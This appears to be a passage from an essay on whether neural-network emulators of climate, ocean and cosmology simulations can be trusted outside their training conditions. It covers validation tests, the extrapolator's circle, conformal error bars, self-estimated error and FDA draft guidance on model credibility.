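### An ocean from 6,000 years ago

Subel and Zanna tested their emulator on a case with a known right answer. The emulator learned from CESM2, a physical climate model that had also simulated the climate of the mid-Holocene, 6,000 years ago. As described earlier, nearly all the temperatures and salinities in the mid-Holocene ocean lie within the training range, so the test mainly shows how the emulator handles new patterns of forcing.

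The emulator advances the ocean one month at a time. Its inputs are the current temperature and salinity at every depth, the heat entering at the surface, the force of the wind in two directions, and the sunlight. Subel and Zanna trained it on 3,500 months of a CESM2 run with constant pre-industrial conditions. They then drove it with the forcings of the mid-Holocene, when the Earth's axis was slightly more tilted and the Earth came closest to the Sun in a different season.

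A good match in this test could be misleading, because CESM2 computes the heat entering the ocean partly from the ocean's surface temperature. The input therefore contains some of the answer, as the Zel'dovich displacements do in the cosmology network. To find out how much, Subel and Zanna built two comparison models that predict the ocean directly from that month's forcings. One is a linear formula for each location, and the other is a network with the emulator's design but without the ocean's current state as an input. The table gives the correlation between each model's pattern of change and CESM2's.

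| Change from pre-industrial to mid-Holocene | Emulator | Network without ocean state | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal range, upper 500 m of the Pacific | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Size of temperature fluctuations, upper 200 m worldwide | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Average temperature, tropical Pacific | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Average temperature, upper 150 m of the Atlantic | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

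The first two rows are good evidence that the emulator has learned something about how the ocean works, because neither comparison model could predict these changes from the forcings. The last two rows are weaker evidence, since the network without the ocean state did about as well or better. The linear formula's El Niño index had a correlation of 0.90 with CESM2's, which makes the emulator's correlation of above 0.98 less impressive.

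The emulator's changes were too small. For the seasonal range in the Pacific, their spread was 0.66 times that of CESM2's changes. This weakness appeared only in the unfamiliar climate. Subel and Zanna trained a second emulator on the mid-Holocene run, and when each emulator ran in the climate it was trained on, the difference between the two had the right size (a ratio of 1.03). For the change in average temperature, the first emulator's ratio was 0.62 in the Pacific and 0.33 in the Indian Ocean. The comparison models did worse in the Pacific, recovering only about 0.4 of the true spread.

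The emulator failed in the deeper ocean, where its map of temperature change between 200 and 1,000 metres had a correlation of 0.01 with CESM2's. Much of the ocean slowly cooled in CESM2, but this cooling did not build up in the emulator. Running the emulator for longer would not have helped, because its response stopped changing after about 75 years. It also produced warming in the Pacific just north of 20°N, where CESM2 cooled. This warming would be easy to accept as correct because it lies near the Kuroshio current, where more heat was entering the ocean.

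To see how the emulator combined its inputs, Subel and Zanna changed one forcing at a time and added up the separate responses:

$$R_{\text{all}} \approx R_{\text{heat}} + R_{\text{east–west wind}} + R_{\text{north–south wind}} + R_{\text{sunlight}}$$

The sum of the separate responses correlated at about 0.99 with the response to all the forcings combined in each ocean basin examined. For the shaken tank, adding the separate effects gave the wrong height once depth and shaking interacted. The real ocean may have similar interactions, especially at high latitudes, where sea ice and currents respond to the forcing and alter its effect. The emulator performed worst in the far north, which is consistent with such interactions but doesn't prove they were the cause, because nobody has run CESM2 with one mid-Holocene forcing at a time.

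Subel and Zanna also compared copies of the emulators saved at different stages of training. Most had a test error between 0.18 and 0.36 °C in the climate they had trained on, but this error poorly predicted the quality of their forced response. In the Pacific, copies with a larger test error tended, if anything, to have a better response. In the Atlantic, a larger test error went with a better response in some emulators and a worse one in others.

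The two pre-industrial emulators, trained from different random starts, lost most of their skill in the new climate after about fifty passes through the data. The average correlation in the Pacific fell from roughly 0.4–0.7 to 0.21 in one and 0.12 in the other, and in the Atlantic it fell to about zero. Keeping the copy with the lowest test error, as is usual, would not have prevented this.

The published results for the pre-industrial emulator come from an early copy, though not the one with the best scores. Subel and Zanna chose it because the mid-Holocene test had shown the later decline. Someone projecting a climate that no physical model has simulated would have no such test to guide the choice, and might get a worse emulator than the table suggests.

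### Seasons as a stand-in for climate change

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues proposed training a network on winter and testing it on summer. Conditions differ greatly between the two seasons, and the test needs no simulation of another climate because the data already exist. The idea comes from climate science, where researchers use a physical model's seasonal cycle to judge its predictions of long-term warming.

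To check whether the seasons are a good substitute, they randomly generated 200 small network designs. Each network predicts a month's rainfall at one place from air temperature, humidity and the height of a pressure level. They trained one copy of each design on a single season and tested it on the opposite season, and trained another copy on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, designs with smaller errors in the opposite season also had significantly smaller errors in the later years. In the fourth region, climate change affected the designs too similarly to rank them.

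This evidence is useful but limited. The researchers compared plain errors, so a design that was simply better at predicting rainfall could do well on both tests without being more robust. The result also shows only how the designs rank, and doesn't show how large their errors will be in a warmer world. Today's seasons also contain no examples of air hotter than today's hottest tropics.

The researchers also applied the seasonal test to the 336 climate networks described earlier. Their errors, relative to those of networks trained on the test season, grew with the energy distance. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.57 in the four regions and from 0.34 to 0.54 for the seven designs. The researchers concluded that "no current emulator" has learned the physics well enough to generalise beyond its training distribution.

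That conclusion goes well beyond the test. All seven designs predict what happens in a single column of air, so the test included no emulator of the whole atmosphere or ocean. All the data came from one physical model, and each network learned from one season in one region, a much narrower training set than a working emulator would have. Rising error alone also doesn't show when an emulator becomes inadequate, and the paper gives no threshold.

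The ocean emulator is at least a partial counterexample. It reproduced the pattern of a seasonal cycle that it had never received in training, and the comparison models show that it did not simply take this pattern from its inputs. NeuralGCM's land warming under seas 4 K warmer is another counterexample, in conditions further from the training data. But both successes were incomplete or hard to verify, and the ocean emulator's changes were a third too small even with familiar temperatures. The evidence supports the narrower claim that accuracy usually falls as conditions move away from the training data, by an amount that depends on the emulator and the quantity it predicts.

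### Splitting the problem into clear and cloudy skies

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also tried to make networks more robust by dividing the task into parts that work the same way in every season. They chose the radiation that reaches the ground, as sunlight and as heat from the atmosphere. Clouds change both, so they treated clear and cloudy skies separately:

$$\text{radiation} = (1-w)\,f_{\text{clear}} + w\,f_{\text{cloudy}}$$

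Here $w$ is the cloudiness, from 0 to 1. In a cloudier season, $w$ is higher, but $f_{\text{clear}}$ and $f_{\text{cloudy}}$ can stay the same. This is a form of compositional generalisation.

The physical version uses textbook formulas for $f_{\text{clear}}$ and $f_{\text{cloudy}}$, with 38 adjustable numbers in total. The "compositional" version replaces these formulas with small networks, each of which receives only the inputs relevant to its part. The clear-sky network for heat radiation receives the temperature, humidity, air pressure and heat rising from the ground. The cloudiness still comes from the physical version. This approach splits up the task, whereas the climate-invariant variables of Beucler and colleagues change how the inputs are expressed.

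The researchers measured robustness by the same error ratio as in the seasonal test. The physical version had the most stable ratio but the lowest accuracy in the season it was fitted to. Ordinary networks were accurate in the season they were trained on but lost more accuracy in the others. The compositional network's robustness was between the two, and it was much more accurate than the physical version. The pattern was the same whichever season they used for training.

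The split may not be the only reason the compositional network was more robust. It also had only a quarter as many weights as the plain network, and it was trained with dropout, a standard method against overfitting, while the plain network was not. Either difference could have contributed.

A model with a stable ratio can still have a large error. If one network's error doubles from 1 to 2 in a new season while another's stays at 3, the second is more robust but the first is still more accurate. The plain network lost more accuracy between seasons than the more robust models did, but it remained more accurate than them in every season tested. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues leave open which kind of model is preferable for an unknown future. The answer depends on whether conditions will move far enough from the training data to make the plain network less accurate than the others.

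## What would justify relying on a prediction for unseen conditions

When nobody can check a prediction in time to use it, the usual argument for trusting it appeals to the model's record:

1. The model was accurate in earlier conditions that were absent from its training data.
2. The new condition resembles those earlier ones in every respect that affects the model's accuracy.
3. So the model will probably be accurate in the new condition too.

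The first premise is easier to check than the second, although a model's record can make it look more reliable than it is. Subel and Zanna, for instance, used the mid-Holocene test to choose a copy of their ocean emulator, so that copy's score in the same test is not fully independent evidence. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) raises the more general objection that nobody can list in advance every circumstance in which a model might fail. This is also true of conventional scientific models, but it is a bigger problem for neural networks because the case for them rests more on their record and less on theory.

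The cosmology emulator MG-NECOLA shows how the second premise can fail. It handled modified gravity and massive neutrinos separately but not together, although its separate successes might have suggested that it could. The researchers needed the full simulation to find this out, and that simulation was what the emulator was supposed to replace.

### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about how biologists and social scientists apply results from one population to another. For example, researchers test suspected carcinogens on rats because they can't run the experiment on people. The results are useful only if rats and people are alike in the ways that matter. But showing this seems to require already knowing what the substance does in people, which would make the rat experiment unnecessary.

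One response is to assume that the two populations are alike unless we know of a reason to think otherwise. Trott points out in the review *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that this assumption would make extrapolation easier to justify the less we know about the populations, because we would know of fewer differences between them.

Steel's solution, comparative process tracing, is to divide the causal process into stages and compare the stages where an important difference is likely. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds, which cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers compared how rats, mice and humans break the poisons down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, only mice made the poisons harmless very effectively. The researchers could therefore establish that the rat was the better model for humans without exposing anyone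 to the poisons.

Human cells in a laboratory dish had more of the relevant DNA damage than cells in living rats, so the size of the effect in rats might be a lower limit for people. Trott adds that a sceptic would want to test rat cells in a dish too, since the dish itself could explain the difference.

Partial knowledge of this kind is often available for learned simulators. Physicists could calculate, without simulating any new universe, that the second-order rule for cosmic structure hardly depends on the matter density. Scientists can already measure in the laboratory how much water vapour air holds at temperatures that will become common only in a warmer climate. This is one reason relative humidity was a sensible input for Beucler and colleagues, who wanted methods that need no samples from the future climate.

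Such knowledge supports only the stages it covers. The vapour measurement, for example, is not evidence of how storm clouds will organise in warmer air.

### Philosophers on machine-learned climate models

Conventional climate models either calculate a physical process directly or represent it indirectly, with a simplified formula called a parameterisation. In *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?*, Kawamleh argues that neural networks which replace these formulas don't represent the processes in either way, and that this makes the models' predictions less reliable. Kawamleh also blames this lack of representation for the networks' widespread failure to generalise.

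The evidence for this diagnosis is mixed. NeuralGCM's conventional solver may explain why it predicted extra warming over land. But Beucler and colleagues greatly reduced their networks' errors in a warmer climate by changing only the inputs, without building any process into the networks. Kawamleh could reply that the new inputs contained the missing knowledge of the processes. That seems right, but it means a network can generalise without internal parts that correspond to physical processes, as long as knowledge of those processes constrains its predictions in some other way.

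Majszak, Jebeile and Lam see less contrast between the two kinds of model. They argue that machine-learned parameterisations still require partly subjective expert judgement, much as conventional ones do when modellers choose and tune their formulas.

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. On this view, justification depends on the model's reliability where people use it, which is often lower than its accuracy on a curated test set. The paper also argues that even a reliable model can fail to provide knowledge, and adds a "safety" condition, which in its usual form requires that the belief could not easily have been false. ACE2's land warming, for example, was correct but unsafe, because it disappeared when researchers held carbon dioxide constant.

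*How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (2026) reports that climate scientists hesitate to use emulators partly because the tools' assumptions and limits are poorly understood. It recommends explicitly testing whether an emulator generalises to other scenarios, scales, variables and climate models before it is used outside the context it was developed for.

### What each safeguard can detect

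One test withholds a whole regime from training, as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones. It shows whether a given design and training method can produce accurate predictions for a known type of unseen condition. However, developers normally train the final model on all their data, so the model people use differs from the one tested.

How demanding the test is also depends on how much the withheld regime differs from the remaining data. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found that earlier tests of climate emulators typically covered three scenarios or fewer and had no common measure of how far conditions had shifted. They measured the shift in the historical record using temperature, rainfall, moisture and the height of a pressure level. The evidence of a shift from the 1979–1988 distribution was stronger for later periods. A sensible rule would be to withhold a regime that differs from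 the remaining data at least as much as the intended conditions probably will.

Tests on cases with exact solutions, such as the spheres and waves used to test the cosmology network, can show that a simulator has learned a wrong rule even where the reference simulation is inaccurate. But only simple cases have exact solutions, so these tests miss errors that arise when many processes interact.

A conservation check tests whether a total that should stay constant under the laws of physics does so in the prediction. Suppose a network predicts a wave in a tank divided into four equal columns. It gives water depths of 12, 8, 11 and 9 cm, when the correct depths are 8, 12, 9 and 11 cm. Both sets add up to 40 cm, so the predicted volume of water is correct and the prediction passes, even though the wave is in the wrong place. Failing the check proves that the prediction contains an error, but passing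 is only weak evidence that the prediction is right, because many wrong states have the same total. Passing provides no evidence if the network's design guarantees the correct total.

Spot runs of the reference simulation measure the error directly, in the conditions that matter. If $n$ runs chosen at random from the intended conditions all agree with the network, then with 95% confidence the network fails in at most a fraction

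$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

of those conditions. For 10 runs this limit is 26%, and it takes 59 runs to bring it below 5%. Spot runs can't reveal an error that the network has copied from the reference simulation. Random choice can also easily miss rare extremes, so it is worth placing some additional runs there on purpose.

A distance-based warning measures how far a new input lies from the training inputs. It can be triggered by inputs that are new but harmless, and, like the energy distance, it can't detect a change in the rule. It also misses influences that are not among the inputs, such as a charged surface beyond a local network's reach. The calculated limit on extrapolation in dynamical systems is similarly incomplete because it covers only one source of error. Distances are still useful for deciding where to place spot runs.

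### When several models agree

Another common safeguard is to train several networks from different random starts and compare their predictions. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong. The comparison is a good way to detect underspecification, but agreement doesn't show that the networks are right.

Suppose the highest wave in a shaken tank rises by 2 cm for each unit of shaking strength up to a strength of 5. Beyond that, the waves break and the height stays at 10 cm. Three networks train on strengths from 0 to 4 and learn slopes of 1.98, 2.00 and 2.02. At a strength of 8, they predict 15.84, 16.00 and 16.16 cm. The predictions differ by at most 0.32 cm, but all three are about 6 cm too high.

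The reason is a simple identity. For $K$ models with predictions $f_k$, an average prediction $\bar f$ and a true value $y$,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k-y)^2 = (\bar f-y)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k-\bar f)^2$$

The left side is the average squared error. Disagreement between the models measures only the last term, about 0.02 in this example, while the shared error contributes 36. Networks with the same design and training data are likely to share errors. For example, the five weather networks trained without strong cyclones all predicted a weak Hurricane Lee. Adding a model of a different kind, such as a conventional simulation, makes a shared mistake less likely.

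### Error bars with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction is a method that puts error bars around any model's predictions and guarantees how often the true value will fall within them. The user sets aside $n$ examples that played no part in training, records the size of the model's error on each, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a hit rate of $1-\alpha$, the prediction for a new input $x$ is

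$$f(x) \pm q, \qquad q = \text{the error in position } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

With 99 set-aside tanks and a hit rate of 90%, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. If a new tank comes from the same distribution as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This works even for a poor network, which gets wide error bars.

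The guarantee is an average over all the tanks. If 80% of tanks are calm and the error bars always contain the true value for them, the bars could miss the true value for half of the rough tanks and still contain it for 90% of tanks overall.

If the new tanks come from a different distribution, their errors may tend to be larger, and the ranking argument fails. For a covariate shift there is a remedy, provided that the user knows the ratio between the two distributions:

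$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

The user then gives each set-aside error a weight of $w(x)$. If 10% of the old tanks were rough and 50% of the new ones will be, a rough tank gets a weight of 5 and a calm one about 0.56, so each error on a rough tank counts nine times as much as one on a calm tank. If the user has to estimate $w(x)$, the guarantee becomes approximate. The method also assumes that the rule from input to output stays the same, so no weighting of errors from tanks on Earth would give valid error bars for tanks on the Moon.

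Reweighting can't help outside the support of the old distribution. If no set-aside tank is more than half full, the user has no errors from fuller tanks to give more weight when predicting for a tank that is three-quarters full. The exact method also gives the new case a share of the total weight and treats its error as infinite. As $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ approaches zero, this share approaches 100% and the error bar becomes infinitely wide, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the prediction useless.

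A user can instead get error bars from nine reference runs chosen at random from the new conditions. The largest of the nine errors gives error bars with a 90% hit rate, meaning that they contain the reference result 90% of the time. The runs must be separate, because errors at different moments in the same run are related. The 90% is an average over all the sets of nine runs that could have been chosen, and there is a 13% chance that a particular set will give error bars with a true hit rate below 80%.

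### An emulator that estimates its own error

A network can also be trained to output an estimate of its own error, which requires no reference runs at the time of use. Ross and Battaglia (2026), in *Emulation of the Halo Mass Function with Neural Networks*, did this in October 2026 with an emulator that predicts how many halos above a given mass a universe contains. A count of $N$ halos varies randomly by about $\sqrt{N}$, which is known as shot noise, so they measured the error in those units:

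$$B = \frac{|N_p - N_s|}{\sqrt{N_s}}, \qquad C = B^2 + (B-\sigma_p)^2$$

$N_p$ is the predicted count and $N_s$ is the count in the reference simulation. The network also outputs $\sigma_p$, its estimate of $B$. Training minimises $C$, whose first term penalises inaccurate counts and whose second penalises inaccurate error estimates. After training, the network can output $\sigma_p$ even for a universe that nobody has simulated.

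Ross and Battaglia tested the emulator on three sets of simulations. Each time, they trained it on all but one combination of parameters and then used it to predict the results for the one left out. Of about 1.2 million predictions, 88% were within the shot noise and 99.9% within three times the shot noise.

Only MassiveNus, a set of simulations covering 102 combinations of neutrino mass, matter density and initial amplitude, produced more large errors than chance could explain. In that set, 0.78% of predictions were wrong by more than three times the shot noise. The network's own estimate of this ratio was also above 3 for 76% of these predictions, including all 65 that were wrong by more than ten times the shot noise. The large errors it missed made up 0.19% of the MassiveNus predictions, less than the 0.27% or so expected from random variation alone. In the other two sets, the network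 flagged none of the large errors, but these made up only 0.03% of predictions, so chance can account for them.

The model's estimate of its own error therefore worked well for universes outside the training set. But all of these universes were within the parameter ranges of the simulations, with some at the edge, including one with the highest neutrino mass in its set. Ross and Battaglia also intend $\sigma_p$ to flag predictions beyond those ranges, but they didn't test it there.

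The error estimate $\sigma_p$ may not work beyond the training range, because it comes from the same network as the count and is therefore an extrapolation too. The network uses the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1. As the inputs move ever further from the training data in a fixed direction, $\sigma_p$ must approach a constant, however large the real error becomes. That constant might be high enough to serve as a warning, but nothing in the training ensures this.

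### What a wrong prediction costs

The amount of evidence a user needs depends on what happens if the prediction is wrong. Screening needs the least, because someone checks the selected candidates afterwards. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 possible materials are useful, and that a network selects 500, of which 80 are useful. More than four-fifths of its selections are wrong, but the researchers still find most of the useful materials by checking only a twentieth of the candidates. They never learn about the 20 useful materials that the network rejected, which could well be the most unusual ones. Checking a small random sample of the rejected materials would give some idea of how many useful ones the network misses.

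Thousands of emulated simulations that fill the gaps between a few hundred computationally intensive ones can share a bias, which doesn't cancel over many simulations as random errors partly do. Ross and Battaglia note that standard formulas for halo counts are accurate to about 5%, which isn't good enough for the next generation of surveys. If a measurement is precise to 1% and an emulator is 3% too high everywhere, the bias is three times the measurement's uncertainty, and the emulated universes will still look normal. Cosmologists can guard against this by running the reference simulation at the parameter values they infer.

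A missed event can cost far more than a false alarm when issuing warnings. If a protective measure costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$, it is worth taking on average when the probability of the event exceeds $C/L$. An evacuation that costs 1 million dollars and would prevent a loss of 50 million is therefore worthwhile at any probability above 2%. A model that never predicts storms stronger than those in its training data would never trigger an evacuation for a stronger one. Forecasters can reduce this risk by running a conventional model alongside the network, and they find out within days which one was right.

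Policy is the hardest case because a decision, such as building a sea wall, may be impossible to reverse and may depend on a projection that nobody can check for decades. Policy can also change the system being predicted. In Steel's example, an irrigation project let Malaysian villagers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Poor labourers gained at first, but landowners then had to harvest quickly between crops and found it better to rent machines than to hire people, which reduced the labourers' wages. Policy doesn't change the laws of the atmosphere, but it does change emissions and land use, and climate emulators may depend on both. It seems safest to use an emulator to explore many options and a physical model to check the few on which the decision depends.

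### What official rules require

In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drafted a procedure for matching the evidence to the risk. It covers AI models that provide evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but excludes drug discovery, where much of the work is screening. The FDA uses "credibility" to mean trust, established by evidence, in a model's performance for a particular use, which is stricter than the meaning of "credible output" in the discussion of climate emulators.

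The procedure has seven steps. A company defines the question and the model's role in answering it (its "context of use"), then assesses the risk. It plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a model alone decides which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. The risk is high because the decision rests on the model and the drug can have a life-threatening side effect. In the second, a model checks from images whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model's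 influence is low and the risk is medium.

Companies can compensate for an uncertain model by adding independent evidence, which is also one of the remedies FDA's draft guidance lists for an inadequate model. The draft sets no general accuracy threshold, but it recommends stricter criteria for riskier models.

For unfamiliar conditions, the FDA asks companies to test a model on independent data, for example from a different clinical trial or health care system, and to explain how these data apply to the intended use. It also recommends monitoring models that stay in use, because new inputs may differ from the training data. These requirements are sensible when someone can collect data from the conditions of use, but they help less with a projection for 2100, because those data don't exist yet.

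The guidance is not binding. FDA still describes it as a draft on its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, which lists publications up to January 2026, and Drug Discovery News lists it as awaiting finalisation. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

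FDA based the first three steps on V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for physics-based models of medical devices. The standard's approach to risk transfers easily to neural networks, because the harm from a wrong decision doesn't depend on what kind of model produced it. The evidence transfers less easily, because engineers often have independent reasons to expect a physics-based model's equations to hold beyond the tested cases, but a network trained on that model's output needs a separate argument that it follows the same equations there.
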